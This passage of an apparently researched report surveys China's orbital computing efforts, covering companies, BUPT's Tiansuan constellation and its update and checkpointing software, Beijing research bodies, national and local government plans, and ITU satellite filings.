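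Consortium members supplied much of the rest. The laser terminal came from Laser Starcom, a Beijing startup that had earlier run a 400-gigabit-per-second link between two of its own satellites, according to Xinhua. That is four times the top speed of the links on the Three-Body satellites. Beijing Daily does not give the speed of the terminal on Chenguang-1.

By late November 2026 the operators had tested the satellite's power, computing and cooling systems. They had also run inference and training on it with six AI models, four specialized and two general. One of the specialized models comes from Zhongke Tianta, a Xi'an company in the consortium. The model monitors the satellite's own equipment, diagnoses faults and tries to predict them, and it continues to train on the data it collects, according to 李 (2026), in *在轨验证“智驾”技术！中科天塔AI大模型随算力试验卫星出征太空* ("Zhongke Tianta's AI model goes to space").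 This is a sensible first job for an orbital computer because the data originates on board and a constellation of thousands of satellites would be expensive to monitor by hand.

The institute has since opened the satellite to outside users, who can book its computing, power, cooling and control systems for their own tests. Beijing Youth Daily reports that the city has two such platforms in orbit, with more than 100 users between them.

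These results show that a commercial server can work in orbit for four months, but not yet whether the new solar cells and radiator are good enough for a larger center. To judge that, engineers would need to know how much power the cells deliver after months of radiation and how long the server can run at full load before it overheats. The institute has promised to release test results, but the November announcement contained no such measurements.

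### Xingshu Tiansuan and the Shanghai gigawatt

Shanghai Xingshu Tiansuan Space Technology is developing the Xingshu constellation with Fudan University. Shanghai treats the constellation as a flagship project. The plan has a trial phase of 14 satellites, a commercial phase of 150, and a third phase that would bring the total to about 1,000. Chi Nan of Fudan said customers such as shipping companies, banks and government agencies could rent computing power by the hour (Ling).

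The first group has three satellites, which the partners presented as models of a larger system, according to 第一财经's *WAIC重磅｜上海“星枢计划”首发星座正式发布* (2026) ("Shanghai's Xingshu Plan unveils its first constellation"). A main satellite does most of the computing. A weather satellite measures atmospheric temperature and moisture, and an imaging satellite in a very low orbit photographs the ground. The two smaller satellites send their data by laser to the main one, which combines it and sends down only the conclusions.

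Keeping those three connected will be harder than linking satellites that follow each other in the same orbit. The main satellite will probably fly higher than the imaging satellite. Satellites in lower orbits circle the Earth faster, so the imaging satellite would repeatedly overtake the main one and pass out of its view. The imaging satellite carries its own 2-POPS computer, so it can keep working while out of view.

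The main satellite has a planned power of 15 kilowatts and a computing capacity of 32 petaflops, the same figure ADA Space gives for one of its October satellites. Its solar panels combine conventional cells with perovskite, a cheap material that absorbs different colours of light. Perovskite cells have tended to degrade quickly on the ground, so it is unclear how long they would last in orbit. Liquid flows through very fine channels next to the chips and carries their heat to a large fold-out radiator. Shedding 15 kilowatts at 27 °C would take about 37 square metres of radiator.

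Xingshu's published design is far smaller than the gigawatt scale some accounts describe. If all 1,000 satellites had 15 kilowatts each, the total would be 15 megawatts, or 1.5 percent of a gigawatt. The real total would probably be lower, because two thirds of the satellites in the commercial phase are the smaller edge-computing type.

The gigawatt figure seems to belong to another Shanghai project, Dongfang Tiansuan's Mingzhu ("Pearl") constellation. A 第一财经 headline on September 14, 2026 linked Shanghai's gigawatt ambition to Mingzhu by name. *China's space-computing race moves beyond single satellites* (Yu, 2026) appeared a day later with a subtitle in which that ambition "lands in orbit", but Mingzhu's first test satellite did not launch until a month after that.

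Dongfang Tiansuan announced the Mingzhu plan that September and put hardware into orbit before Xingshu. The company reports that one of the eight ADA Space satellites launched in October is a test satellite for Mingzhu and that six of the eight carry the company's computers (东方天算, 2026). Each computer has a peak speed of about 2 petaflops and 16 terabytes of storage, so the six together hold 96 terabytes, more than three times as much as the first 12 Three-Body satellites. The company next wants to test Chinese-made chips, optical computing and new power systems, but it gave no dates. It also gave no power figure for its satellites, and nothing it has flown is evidence that it can reach a gigawatt.

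### Zhongke Tiansuan

Zhongke Tiansuan, also called Comospace, was founded in 2024 and builds computers for other companies' satellites. Its Aurora 1000 computer flies on one of the Jilin-1 satellites, a commercial series that photographs the Earth. By early December 2025, the computer had worked in orbit for more than 1,000 days, according to Xinhua.

A thousand days before December 2025 is March 2023, so the computer was in orbit before the company existed. The founders probably developed it in an earlier job or at a research institute and brought the project with them, so the long operating record belongs more to the hardware and the team than to the company.

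Zhongke Tiansuan uses industrial-grade chips, which are cheaper and faster than chips made for space but more sensitive to radiation. A single charged particle can change a bit in memory or crash a processor. The engineers therefore duplicate parts of the system and design it to correct errors as they occur and restart automatically after a crash. Almost three years of operation, about the minimum design life of an ADA Space satellite, suggests that this approach can work for a small computer. A large data center would have many thousands of chips and therefore many more faults to handle each day.

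The successor, Aurora 5000, has a Chinese-made graphics processor, and the company planned to test it in orbit in 2026. It is unclear whether that test has taken place. Engineers are also experimenting with cooling loops that use fluid to move heat away from the hottest chips.

Liu Yaoqi, the chief executive, expects the market to develop in stages. Satellites would first process their own images, then help run large communications networks, and finally serve users on the ground, such as self-driving cars and fishing fleets. The company also wants to build a "space supercomputer" in low Earth orbit but has not announced its size or a date. Liu's sequence is more cautious than Beijing's because each stage could earn money before the next begins.

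### Newer companies in Guangzhou and Beijing

Two other companies put their first satellites into orbit in the autumn of 2026. Yusuan Xinghe set up in Guangzhou's Haizhu District in May of that year and plans a group of 24 computing satellites. Its first two flew on the October 14 rocket, Southern Metropolis Daily (2026) reported that evening in *探索“天数天算”，琶洲太空智算星组两颗算力卫星成功发射* ("Two computing satellites of the Pazhou group launched"). The district wants at least 24 satellites in commercial use within three years.

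The company sells the output of its own AI model, which draws conclusions directly from raw satellite images. Customers can connect their software to the model or ask it questions in a chat window, and some have paid in advance. The company's team claims to have run an earlier commercial test on a computing satellite at the 2025 algorithms competition in Guangzhou. This may be the trial that PCI Technology ran on an ADA Space satellite.

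The other company is Chaozhisuan, from Beijing. Its Chaozhisuan-1 satellite launched on September 20, on the same rocket as PEGA-SUS1. *“超智算一号”卫星成功发射 天数天算工程化落地迈出关键一步* ("Chaozhisuan-1 satellite launched"; Shanghai Securities News, 2026) calls it a node in a future computing network in space. In practice, it is an imaging satellite with an AI computer that picks out targets in its own pictures, a form of on-orbit edge computing. The company intends to build a constellation but has not announced its size.

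Satellites of this kind account for some of the large totals in official statements. A Beijing official said in November 2026 that organizations in the city had operated or helped build 39 satellites capable of AI computing. Of these, only Chenguang-1 is known to be a test module for the 16 planned centers.

### The companies compared

The table separates hardware in orbit from plans, as of early December 2026. "By" before a date means the company existed by then but may be older. A dash means no figure or name is available.

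| Company | Founded | Backers or official partners | In orbit | Next dated milestone | Power per satellite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orbital Chenguang, with the Astro-future Institute | By November 2025 (institute by June 2025) | Lenovo and the city of Beijing (institute) | Chenguang-1 | First constellation by the end of 2027 | 6 kW maximum in orbit; about 1 GW planned per center |
| Xingshu Tiansuan | By July 2026 | Fudan University, the city of Shanghai | None known | — | 15 kW planned for the main satellite |
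| Dongfang Tiansuan | By September 2026 | — | One test satellite, and computers on six ADA Space satellites | — | — |
| Zhongke Tiansuan | 2024 | — | Aurora 1000, on a Jilin-1 satellite | Aurora 5000 test, planned for 2026 | — |
| Yusuan Xinghe | May 2026 | Haizhu District, Guangzhou | Two satellites | 24 satellites in use by about 2029 | — |
| Chaozhisuan | By September 2026 | Shijingshan District, Beijing | Chaozhisuan-1 | — | — |

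## What do the universities, laboratories and new research centers contribute?

Universities and state laboratories have contributed mostly software, flight tests and fast laser links. The longest-running programme, the Tiansuan constellation of Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications (BUPT), began more than three years before the first Three-Body satellites flew. Since August 2026 it has offered a computing cloud, which lets users run jobs on satellites they do not operate. Two new bodies in Beijing aim to bring this kind of research into industry, but few transfers to companies have been documented so far.

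### The Tiansuan constellation

BUPT and its partners started the project in October 2021 with three planned phases of 6, 24 and 300 satellites (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, *Satellite Computing*, 2023). Five satellites were in orbit by mid-2023. By August 2026 the project had deployed 16 satellites and seven ground stations and supported tests for more than 60 institutions, according to Xinhua's *China's space-based computing cloud starts regular in-orbit services*.

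Some of those 16 have probably stopped working. The first main satellite, BUPT-1, launched on January 15, 2023, and re-entered the atmosphere on January 24, 2025, according to the nanosats.eu database entry *Beiyou-1 Spacecraft*. Spacety, the company that later built Chenguang-1, assembled and operated BUPT-1.

BUPT-1 measured roughly 20 by 20 by 30 centimetres and carried ordinary commercial computers. Two were Raspberry Pi boards, which hobbyists use, and two were Atlas 200 DK boards, which Huawei sells to AI developers and rates at up to 22 TOPS each. The best-equipped Three-Body satellites have more than 30 times as much computing power as one Atlas board. BUPT-1 was valuable for what the team learned about running and changing software in orbit.

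### One job on the computing cloud

The cloud has three connected platforms, one each for the satellites, the ground stations and the customers' jobs. It automates the steps from a user's request to the delivery of results, and the group's research papers describe each step.

A job starts on the ground, where the user submits a program and the team packs it into a container with the libraries and settings it needs to run the same way on different computers. Containers let one satellite run programs written in several languages, and they let engineers replace one program without changing the others.

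The upload is the slowest part. A satellite typically has four to six ground contacts a day, each about ten minutes long, and receives only tens to hundreds of kilobits per second. *SateLight* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an image-processing container of about 940 megabytes. Sending it at 200 kilobits per second takes 10.7 hours, or roughly two weeks of contacts.

Their update system, SateLight, updates a program without resending the whole container. Software on the ground compares the old and new versions, first by folder and then by file. It compares text files line by line and divides other files into chunks based on their content, so that one inserted byte does not make everything after it look new. The satellite receives only the new material and instructions for keeping, deleting or inserting pieces. It then rebuilds the program from the copy it already has.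 For a 10 percent code change in the image-processing program, the upload shrinks to 49 kilobytes and takes two seconds.

SateLight cut transmission time by 57 percent on average, and by up to 91 percent, compared with the best existing method, which sends only the changed files. The time saved was small in absolute terms. The 91 percent case fell from 0.68 seconds to 0.06, and the largest saving in any of the 30 comparisons was about eight seconds. Most of the practical benefit comes from not resending the container, which the existing method also avoids.

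SateLight also keeps the previous version of a program on the satellite, so if an update fails, the satellite can restore that version in about 36 seconds without waiting for the next ground contact. Wen and colleagues ran the comparisons in a simulation, although *AI Infrastructure in Space* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents the results as coming from the BUPT-2 satellite. Wen's team had time for only one test in orbit, in which they successfully updated an encryption program.

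An AI model is harder to upload than a code change. A model with 2 billion parameters takes up about 2 gigabytes at eight bits per parameter, and uploading it at 200 kilobits per second would take three to five weeks of contacts. For now, users of such links will do better with models already on board.

Li and colleagues measured how heat limits the scheduling of computing tasks on the BUPT-1 satellite. With one Atlas board at full load, the surface that carried away its heat took about nine hours to reach its 30 °C limit. With both boards running, it took about 40 minutes. The operating system stopped one task after roughly 50 minutes, and the satellite switched off the other board after about 110 minutes. Together, the two boards completed less than three hours of work before the shutdown, compared with nine for a single board. Adding chips without adding radiator area can therefore reduce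 the amount of computing a satellite does in one stretch.

The battery also limits computing. Several days of continuous computing used an average of about 35 percent of its charge per cycle, above the design limit of 30 percent. Raising the average from 25 to 30 percent shortens the battery's life by about a quarter. Radiation mattered less than heat and power at BUPT-1's altitude of about 490 km. The team saw no radiation errors in several months, although the satellite's computers had no special protection.

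Long AI jobs also have to be able to resume after interruptions. When the team ran Qwen3-VL-2B, a small Alibaba model that analyses images and text, the computer heated from 45 °C to its shutdown temperature of 55 °C in 48 seconds. Answering a question about a video can take several minutes, so an ordinary program would lose its work at every shutdown and might never finish.

The team's solution, a program called Rover, regularly saves the model's intermediate results to storage. After a restart, it first reloads the results that let the most work continue. One request in orbit finished on its third run, after two shutdowns. Rover completed most of its requests, while the standard software completed none.

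These runs probably took place on BUPT-2. Li and colleagues name both satellites, but Alibaba released Qwen3-VL in the autumn of 2025, months after the listed re-entry of BUPT-1. A similar system, OrbitWeaver, has also resumed work after shutdowns in orbit. It made jobs up to about four times as fast, with a runtime overhead of less than 5 percent, according to *Resuming Vision-Language Inference across Onboard Interruptions* (2026).

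While a job runs, the satellite records its temperature, battery charge and the state of its software. One ground station sent commands to BUPT-1 and another received these measurements and the job's results, according to *Deciphering the Enigma of Satellite Computing with COTS Devices* (2024). A job can take hours from start to finish even if the computing takes seconds, because the satellite has to wait for a receiving station. A job that needs a large upload can take weeks.

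### What the cloud's figures leave out

According to Global Times, BUPT says the cloud has served more than 100 users, completed hundreds of computing calls, reached 10 tokens per joule and exceeded 10 percent coverage. Each figure is missing information a customer would need.

The users are probably organizations rather than individuals, judging by the Chinese wording in 何 (2026), *全球首个太空算力云实现常态化在轨试验服务* ("World's first space computing cloud begins regular test service in orbit"). BUPT does not say how many of them paid or used the service again. More than 100 users made a few hundred calls, an average of only a few each, and a call could be a one-second calculation or a day of computing. These numbers are consistent with BUPT's description of the service as a shared test facility.

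BUPT's energy figure comes without the model's name and size, the chip, the numerical precision or the length of the questions and answers. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) puts the usual energy use of language models at 0.0001 to 0.002 watt-hours per token, depending on the model, or about 0.14 to 2.8 tokens per joule. BUPT's figure is roughly 4 to 70 times better. The most likely explanation is a small model, since models with fewer parameters need fewer operations per token.

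The way the team ran the test could also have raised the figure. If a chip uses energy *E* to answer *B* requests with *N* tokens each, its average energy per token is

*E* / (*B* × *N*).

Part of *E* is used to process the question before the first token appears. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) shows that longer answers spread this fixed energy over more tokens, so the energy per token falls even as the total rises. *E* also depends on whether BUPT counted only the chip or included the rest of the satellite.

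Coverage could refer to area, time or something else. If it means the share of the Earth's surface within reach of a computing satellite at any moment, 10 percent is plausible. A satellite 500 km up is at least 10 degrees above the horizon from about 1.5 percent of the surface, so seven well-spaced satellites could cover 10 percent. A user in a given place would then have no satellite within reach about 90 percent of the time.

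### A 5G core network on a satellite

BUPT has also put a 5G core network into orbit. The core is the part of a mobile network that registers users, sets up their connections and directs their data. It normally runs on the ground, even when a satellite relays the signal. A satellite carrying the core could connect a user directly to a program on board, without going through a ground station.

The team first tested this on August 9, 2021, on the satellite TY20. The onboard core registered a user and set up a session with a private 5G network on the ground, according to *Tiansuan Constellation* (2021). *From Earth to Space* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2022) reports that both procedures worked and produced correct signals. The test shows that the software can run in orbit, but a public network would also have to serve many users at once and hand them over from one satellite to the next.

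Coordinating several satellites remains unsolved for computing too. Li and colleagues, including Tiansuan's founder Wang Shangguang, wrote in August 2026 that all three of their case studies still involved single satellites.

### Two new bodies in Beijing

Two research bodies with similar names appeared in Beijing within days of each other in mid-2026. The Beijing Space Computing Innovation Center is in Haidian District, the city's university quarter, and BUPT leads it together with companies. The Beijing Space Intelligent Computing Research Institute is in the Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area, a manufacturing district also called E-Town or Yizhuang. Both are separate from the Astro-future Institute, which is behind the plan for 16 gigawatt-scale centers.

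| | Innovation Center (Haidian) | Research Institute (E-Town) |
|---|---|---|
| Approver or initiator | Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology (approver) | E-Town (initiator); no separate approver known |
| Lead organization | BUPT, with companies | National Information Technology Application Innovation Park |
| Operating company | Beijing Tiansuan Xinglian Technology | None named |
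| Members | 108 prospective alliance members; GalaxySpace is a member of the center | BOE, GalaxySpace, LandSpace, Galactic Energy, Guanyu Xinsuan, Changxin Jidian |
| Research agenda | Chips, onboard computers, satellites and ground testing, large AI models, a space-ground cloud, applications | Chips, laser links, power and cooling, space-ground networks, security standards |
| Dates in 2026 | Established June 1, approval reported June 3, formal unveiling June 29 | Established in late May |

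The Haidian center's dates are confusing because it had two unveilings. Taibo Network's *The Beijing Space Computing Industry Innovation Center has been officially unveiled* (2026) describes a ceremony at an industry conference on June 1, and CCPIT's *Chinese cities make forays into space computing* (2026) gives the same date for the center's establishment. According to Xinhua's *Beijing Approves Space Computing Industry Innovation Center* (2026), Science and Technology Daily reported on June 3 that the city had approved the center and that the official unveiling would take place at the end of the month.

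The confusion between the two bodies probably began in April. That month, the city's economy and information technology bureau, the state academy CAICT and E-Town announced preparations for a "Beijing Space Computing Innovation Center", according to cislunarspace.cn's *Beijing Space Intelligence Computing Research Institute Registered in Beijing Yizhuang* (2026). The Haidian center now has that name, but it is unclear whether the April project moved to Haidian or continued as the E-Town institute. Tom's Hardware's *China unifies tech sector to build grid-free orbiting satellite AI data centers* (2026) describes the Haidian center's approval and research areas but calls it by the E-Town institute's name.

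Together, the E-Town institute's founders could build much of a computing satellite. GalaxySpace makes satellites, LandSpace and Galactic Energy make rockets, BOE makes displays and other electronics, and Changxin Jidian belongs to the memory-chip maker CXMT. The lead organization is a technology park that the industry ministry and the city set up in 2019.

The institute's main public commitment is a test satellite. The deadline is the end of 2028 according to Jiang, but before 2028 according to cislunarspace.cn. This difference of up to a year may come from translation.

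cislunarspace.cn's *Beijing Yizhuang convenes space-computing symposium with BOE, Galaxy Space, LandSpace and others* (2026) describes a division of labour in which Haidian produces algorithms and E-Town produces satellites. The research agendas do not divide so neatly, since both bodies intend to develop chips and networks between space and the ground. GalaxySpace belongs to both and could help coordinate them.

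The Haidian center has produced more so far. At its June 29 event, it released a standard framework for satellite operating systems and a trial version of a service platform, and opened Tiansuan ground stations in Beijing and Hefei, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Space Computing Innovation Center Unveiled* (2026). The cloud that BUPT announced in August may be the finished version of that platform.

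On October 30 the center introduced another platform, which manages satellites and ground computers as one pool. It covers more than 40 satellites and can divide AI inference between space and the ground, according to 新京报's *天地一体化太空算力云平台在京发布 覆盖40余颗卫星算力资源* (2026) ("Space-ground computing cloud launched in Beijing"). Tiansuan had deployed only 16 satellites by August, so most of the 40 must belong to other programmes unless Tiansuan grew very quickly. The center has not named their owners or said how many of the satellites have run jobs through the platform, so "covers" could mean that the satellites have working connections or only that they are listed.

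According to Taibo Network, the center aims to have 200P of computing power by 2027, 3,000P by 2029 and 30,000P by 2030, where P presumably means POPS or petaflops. If the center counts four-bit operations, eight satellites like Chenguang-1 would meet the 2027 target, and 1,200 would meet the 2030 target. The center also aims to raise its "reach rate", probably the same measure as BUPT's coverage, from 15 percent in 2027 to 90 percent in 2030.

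### Laser links to the ground

The slow radio links in BUPT's papers show why other laboratories are working on lasers. In January 2026 the Aerospace Information Research Institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences doubled the speed of AIRSAT-02's laser link to the ground, from 60 to 120 gigabits per second. The team changed only the satellite's software. The longest continuous transmission lasted 108 seconds and carried 12.656 terabits, according to 反熵.

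The link averaged about 117 gigabits per second, so it held almost its full speed throughout. The transmission carried about 1.6 terabytes, more than half the average storage of a Three-Body satellite. A satellite that generates 0.1 petabyte a day would still need 63 such transmissions a day, which would require at least 11 ground stations with four to six daily contacts each.

Pengcheng Nanke-1 is meant to combine a fast link with the other two functions BUPT has tested separately. Pengcheng Laboratory, a research institute in Shenzhen, equipped the roughly 150 kg satellite with 5G equipment, an onboard core network, an AI computer and a laser terminal. It launched on September 20, 2026, on the same rocket as Chaozhisuan-1. As of late September, the laboratory planned to connect user devices, process their signals on board and test a laser link to the ground with a target speed of 100 gigabits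 per second.

Lasers could also solve the upload problem if they worked well from the ground to the satellite. At 1 gigabit per second, less than a hundredth of AIRSAT-02's speed, the container that takes two weeks to upload by radio would take about eight seconds.

### What reaches the companies

BUPT has the clearest link between a laboratory and a company. Wang Shangguang is Tiansuan's chief scientist, dean of BUPT's computer school and director of the Haidian center. The center's operating company, Beijing Tiansuan Xinglian, has its own chief technology officer, Liu Zhipiao, who presented the October platform. BUPT and the company clearly overlap in people and purpose, but neither has published a licence or ownership agreement showing which BUPT software the company uses.

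On November 9, 2026, the Chinese Academy of Sciences institute behind AIRSAT-02 announced a newer project, the Xingyun constellation plan, with Chinese technology companies, according to 帅, 褚 and 王 (2026), *“星云星座计划”发布 我国太空算力网加快部署* ("Xingyun constellation plan released"). The plan covers everything from Chinese-made chips to satellite services. One company involved appears to be Zhongke Xingyun of Hefei, whose chairman, Shao Zongyou, explained the idea in 央视新闻's *太空算力成全球竞争新方向 我国“星云星座计划”亮相* (2026) ("Xingyun constellation plan makes its debut"). The announcement included no launch dates or information on whether the satellites would use AIRSAT-02's laser technology.

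Zhejiang Lab, which does not make satellites, has supplied a satellite-management model for a July 2026 launch, according to *三体计算星座：让算力乘着卫星上天* ("The Three-Body Computing Constellation"; 蒋, 宁 and colleagues, 2026).

In the documented case, companies supplied chips to a university, since BUPT-1 used boards that companies already sold. Both Beijing bodies intend to develop chips for space, but no company is known to have flown one from either. In June 2026 no such chip was in mass production, according to 刘 (2026), *太空算力“星”途：在技术攻关与场景拓展中寻求落地节奏* ("Space computing looks for a path to practical use").

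It is also unclear whether the companies have adopted shared software standards. 刘 also reports that the constellations use different designs, interfaces and protocols, which makes them hard to connect. The Haidian center published its operating-system framework later that month, but no satellite company has announced plans to use it. At the same event, China Mobile presented a plan for common space-ground standards under 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. Such standards could eventually give companies a stronger reason to make their satellites compatible.

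## What do the national and local governments plan?

China's national government has not announced a target for computing satellites or for power in orbit. Its 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) supports some of the necessary technologies, and national agencies are drafting policies and studying a possible national constellation. The large targets and firm dates come from cities, companies and research institutes.

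### The 15th Five-Year Plan

China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan on March 12, 2026. *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes it as a high-level document that sets priorities and shapes later economic, industrial and technology policies. Including a technology in the plan makes official support more likely but does not fund a project or license a satellite.

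The National People's Congress' *China 15th Five Year Plan* (2026) does not mention data centers in orbit or use the term "space computing" in its chapters on industry, infrastructure, research and computing. The closest references are in two lists of projects. An entry on commercial spaceflight calls for work on high-power energy systems, reusable rockets and "general-purpose satellite-borne computers", in the English translation by EUCLERA, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. An entry on satellite internet calls for a service that combines communications, navigation, sensing and computing.

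Neither entry commits the government to a data center in orbit, though supporters of space computing can reasonably cite both. An orbital data center would need high-power energy systems and computers that can run different customers' programs. But the phrase about general-purpose computers could also refer to standard equipment for controlling ordinary satellites.

The chapter on computing power calls for clusters of data centers at national hubs, a feasibility study of very large AI clusters, and closer coordination between computing and green electricity. The infrastructure chapter continues "East Data, West Computing", a programme that moves data processing to western regions with plentiful power. The government thus plans to address the electricity shortage, which is the main argument for the largest orbital projects, mostly by building on the ground.

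These chapters set targets of about 110 gigawatts of nuclear power, 100 gigawatts of offshore wind and 500,000 advanced 5G base stations, but none for computing satellites. The plan also omits space computing from its examples of future industries, which include quantum technology, fusion power and 6G.

### CASC's gigawatt goal

The China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC), the main state-owned space company, has a much more specific goal. In January 2026, about six weeks before the legislature approved the national plan, CASC said it would build "gigawatt-scale space-based digital and intelligent infrastructure" (translation by China in Space). The other three areas in its announcement were space tourism, space resources and traffic management in orbit.

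CASC can direct its own subsidiaries to follow this plan, but a company plan does not bind other companies or oblige the government to pay. The goal still matters because CASC builds the Long March rockets and many of the state's satellites. It also fits the direction of national policy. *China's space economy finds its centre of gravity* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HFW, describes a shift from developing separate space capabilities to integrating them.

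CASC describes three ways to divide computing between satellites and the ground. Satellites could process data sent up from the ground, as a full orbital data center would. Computers on the ground could process data from satellites, which is how most satellite operators work today. Satellites and ground computers could also work on the same job at once. CASC has not said how it would divide the gigawatt among these uses.

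At about 400 watts per square metre, generating a gigawatt would require 2.5 square kilometres of solar cells facing the Sun. CASC has a head start on some of the hardware because China has studied solar power stations in space since 2008 and tested technologies for them since 2013. These stations would need similar panels and cooling systems.

CASC is not known to have published how many satellites it plans, their orbits, or how much of the gigawatt it expects to have by 2030. SpaceNews' *China builds institutional framework for space computing push* (2026) places the goal in the 2026–2030 period. Beijing's plan, which also involves gigawatt-scale centers, schedules assembly in orbit for after 2030. CASC may therefore intend only to begin building the infrastructure by 2030, but its wording does not make this clear.

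### The national policy framework

In June 2026 SpaceNews reported that China was setting up an industrial policy framework for space computing. The framework consisted mainly of two committees that bring companies and researchers together. Neither committee has announced subsidies, production quotas or launch deadlines.

The Space Computing Power Professional Committee was founded in Beijing on April 3. It operates under an industry body initiated by CAICT, the industry ministry's research academy, and works mostly on standards, applications and links between space and the ground. The Space Computing Working Committee followed on June 3 as part of the China Computer Industry Association, under the guidance of the industry ministry's electronics department. Its chairman is Wang Jianyu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. More than 100 organizations had applied to join, from chip designers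 to launch companies.

The committees overlap, which SpaceNews considers typical of Chinese industrial policy. Different parts of the same ministry oversee telecommunications and electronics, and space computing involves both. The committees can write standards and introduce suppliers to customers, but they cannot approve a constellation.

Zhao Ce, a deputy director in the industry ministry, gave the fullest account of the coming policies at the April meeting. According to Science and Technology Daily (2026), in *我国将加快太空算力产业生态培育* ("China to speed up development of a space computing ecosystem"), he proposed:

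- policy measures to guide the construction and use of space computing
- standards for hardware, software, networks and security
- development of radiation-resistant chips and laser links
- trials in areas such as emergency communications and the "low-altitude economy", the Chinese term for drones and other low-flying aircraft.

Zhao gave no dates. That month, Ma reported that China was "set to roll out" policies for the industry, but no dedicated national policy document is known to have followed. Officials were already speaking of an industrial ecosystem six months before The Wire China's article, though Zhao said the ministry still had to cultivate it.

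At the same meeting, Yu Guobin, an official at the defence-industry regulator, the State Administration of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense (SASTIND), said the national space agency had begun a feasibility study for a "space intelligent computing constellation". The agency had held a kick-off meeting and convened a panel of experts. If the government approves the project, China could have a national constellation alongside the company and city programmes, or one that absorbs some of them. Yu did not give its size, cost or operator.

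An earlier national policy helps explain why local governments began supporting computing satellites before the national government had a policy specifically for them. The space agency's commercial space action plan for 2025 to 2027, translated by the Georgetown University research center CSET, encourages local governments to give priority to new space companies in their areas. It also gives private firms access to state-funded technology and test facilities.

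### The local plans

Beijing's science commission and the authority that manages its Zhongguancun technology district announced the city's orbital data center plan in November 2025. The city government is also listed as a "guiding unit" of the Astro-future Institute, according to China in Space, so it does more than give permission. In April 2026 the E-Town development area issued a list of technical problems for companies and laboratories to solve. Chinese governments often use such lists to specify the technology they want and invite teams to compete to develop it. Beijing also supports the two new research bodies in Haidian and E-Town.

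Shanghai's main project is the Xingshu constellation, with about 1,000 planned satellites but no published completion date. Ling reports that its prospective users include weather agencies, emergency services and natural resource authorities. Government bodies could therefore become its first regular customers. Communications feature prominently in the city's wider industrial plan. A summary on the trading platform Webull lists faster deployment of the Thousand Sails internet constellation, reusable rockets, and combining satellite internet with AI and 6G.

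Shanghai companies outside Xingshu have their own designs. Bailing Aerospace is working on a 100-kilowatt computing platform, more than six times the planned power of Xingshu's main satellite. In May 2026, Dongfang Tiansuan and the chip startup Guangbenwei announced an optical computing satellite, which would do some calculations with light instead of electric currents.

In Sichuan, ADA Space has set the targets, not the government. The company wants to connect its 2,800 satellites to more than 100 data centers on the ground, according to Xinhua. The province already has about 30 percent of China's market for satellite payloads. Its aerospace industry was worth around 50 billion yuan ($7.3 billion) in 2025, but that figure covers the whole sector and gives little indication of the size of space computing. Chengdu, the capital, has more than 200 major aerospace companies and 145 facilities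 for testing and early production.

Zhejiang's provincial government is pursuing space computing through a public laboratory it helped to found. Neither the province nor its capital, Hangzhou, is known to have published a space computing plan with its own targets. Tianjin's national supercomputing center and several partners formed a consortium on May 29, 2026, to develop onboard chips, software, solar panels and cooling, according to CCPIT.

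| Place | Main target | Government instruments | Favoured organizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 16 centers of about 1 GW each by 2035 | City-guided institute, research centers, list of technologies to develop | Astro-future Institute, Orbital Chenguang, BUPT |
| Shanghai | About 1,000 satellites, no final date | Flagship municipal project | Fudan University, Xingshu Tiansuan |
| Sichuan and Chengdu | No government target known; ADA Space plans 2,800 satellites by 2035 | Aerospace cluster and testing facilities | ADA Space |
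| Zhejiang and Hangzhou | No government target known; Zhejiang Lab plans about 1,000 satellites by 2032 | Provincial research institute | Zhejiang Lab |
| Tianjin | None known | Consortium around a national supercomputing center | National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin |

### Division of labour or competition

Zhu Keli, founding dean of the China Institute of New Economy, told Xinhua that the regions complement each other and avoid building the same things. Their plans do differ in some ways. Beijing focuses on very large data centers, Shanghai on a rentable network that combines several kinds of satellite, and Chengdu on manufacturing. Companies also buy from each other across provincial borders. Shanghai's Dongfang Tiansuan supplies computers for ADA Space's satellites, and ADA Space's first 12 satellites carry both its own name and Zhejiang Lab's.

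But these arrangements are mostly business contracts, and no national body is known to have assigned the cities their roles. Beijing and Tianjin both want to develop chips, power systems and cooling. Three of the main programmes aim for 1,000 satellites or more, and several plan to sell processing to the same kinds of customers, such as emergency services and shipping companies.

Industry specialists also see a risk of duplication. China Electronics News (2026) reported that at the first expert seminar of the Space Computing Working Committee, in June 2026, the satellite software executive Zhao Junsuo called for shared constellations and common standards to prevent duplicate, low-level projects. He also wanted China to avoid copying foreign designs and to focus on optical computing and on satellites whose functions engineers can change through software.

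The national plan calls for regional industries with complementary strengths and for limits on the incentives that local governments can use to attract investment. At present the cities look more like competitors than partners, although their companies sometimes cooperate. Competition could be useful while nobody knows which design will work, since a failure in one city would not stop the others. It becomes more expensive if each city builds a full constellation that the other cities' customers cannot use.

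### Filings for 203,000 satellites

By the end of 2025, Chinese organizations had filed with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) for frequencies and orbits for about 203,000 satellites, according to a listing document on the website of HKEX, the operator of Hong Kong's stock exchange. At that time, 1,166 Chinese-built satellites were in orbit, according to the same document.

A new Chinese radio-spectrum institute has proposed two constellations, CTC-1 and CTC-2, which account for most of the total. Each would have 96,714 satellites.

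A filing mainly reserves a place in the queue for radio frequencies, and does not give the operator ownership of an orbit. A national government submits it for the operator, describing the orbits, frequencies and signal strengths. Operators that file later generally have to coordinate with earlier ones to avoid interfering with their signals.

The operator has seven years from the filing to put at least one satellite into a planned orbit and use the frequencies for 90 days. For large constellations in the main broadband frequency bands, the ITU then requires 10 percent of the satellites within two more years, 50 percent within five and all of them within seven. For a filing from the end of December 2025, the deadlines would be:

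| Deadline | Share of the constellation | Satellites in one constellation of 96,714 |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2032 | First satellite | 1 |
| End of 2034 | 10 percent | About 9,700 |
| End of 2037 | 50 percent | About 48,400 |
| End of 2039 | 100 percent | 96,714 |

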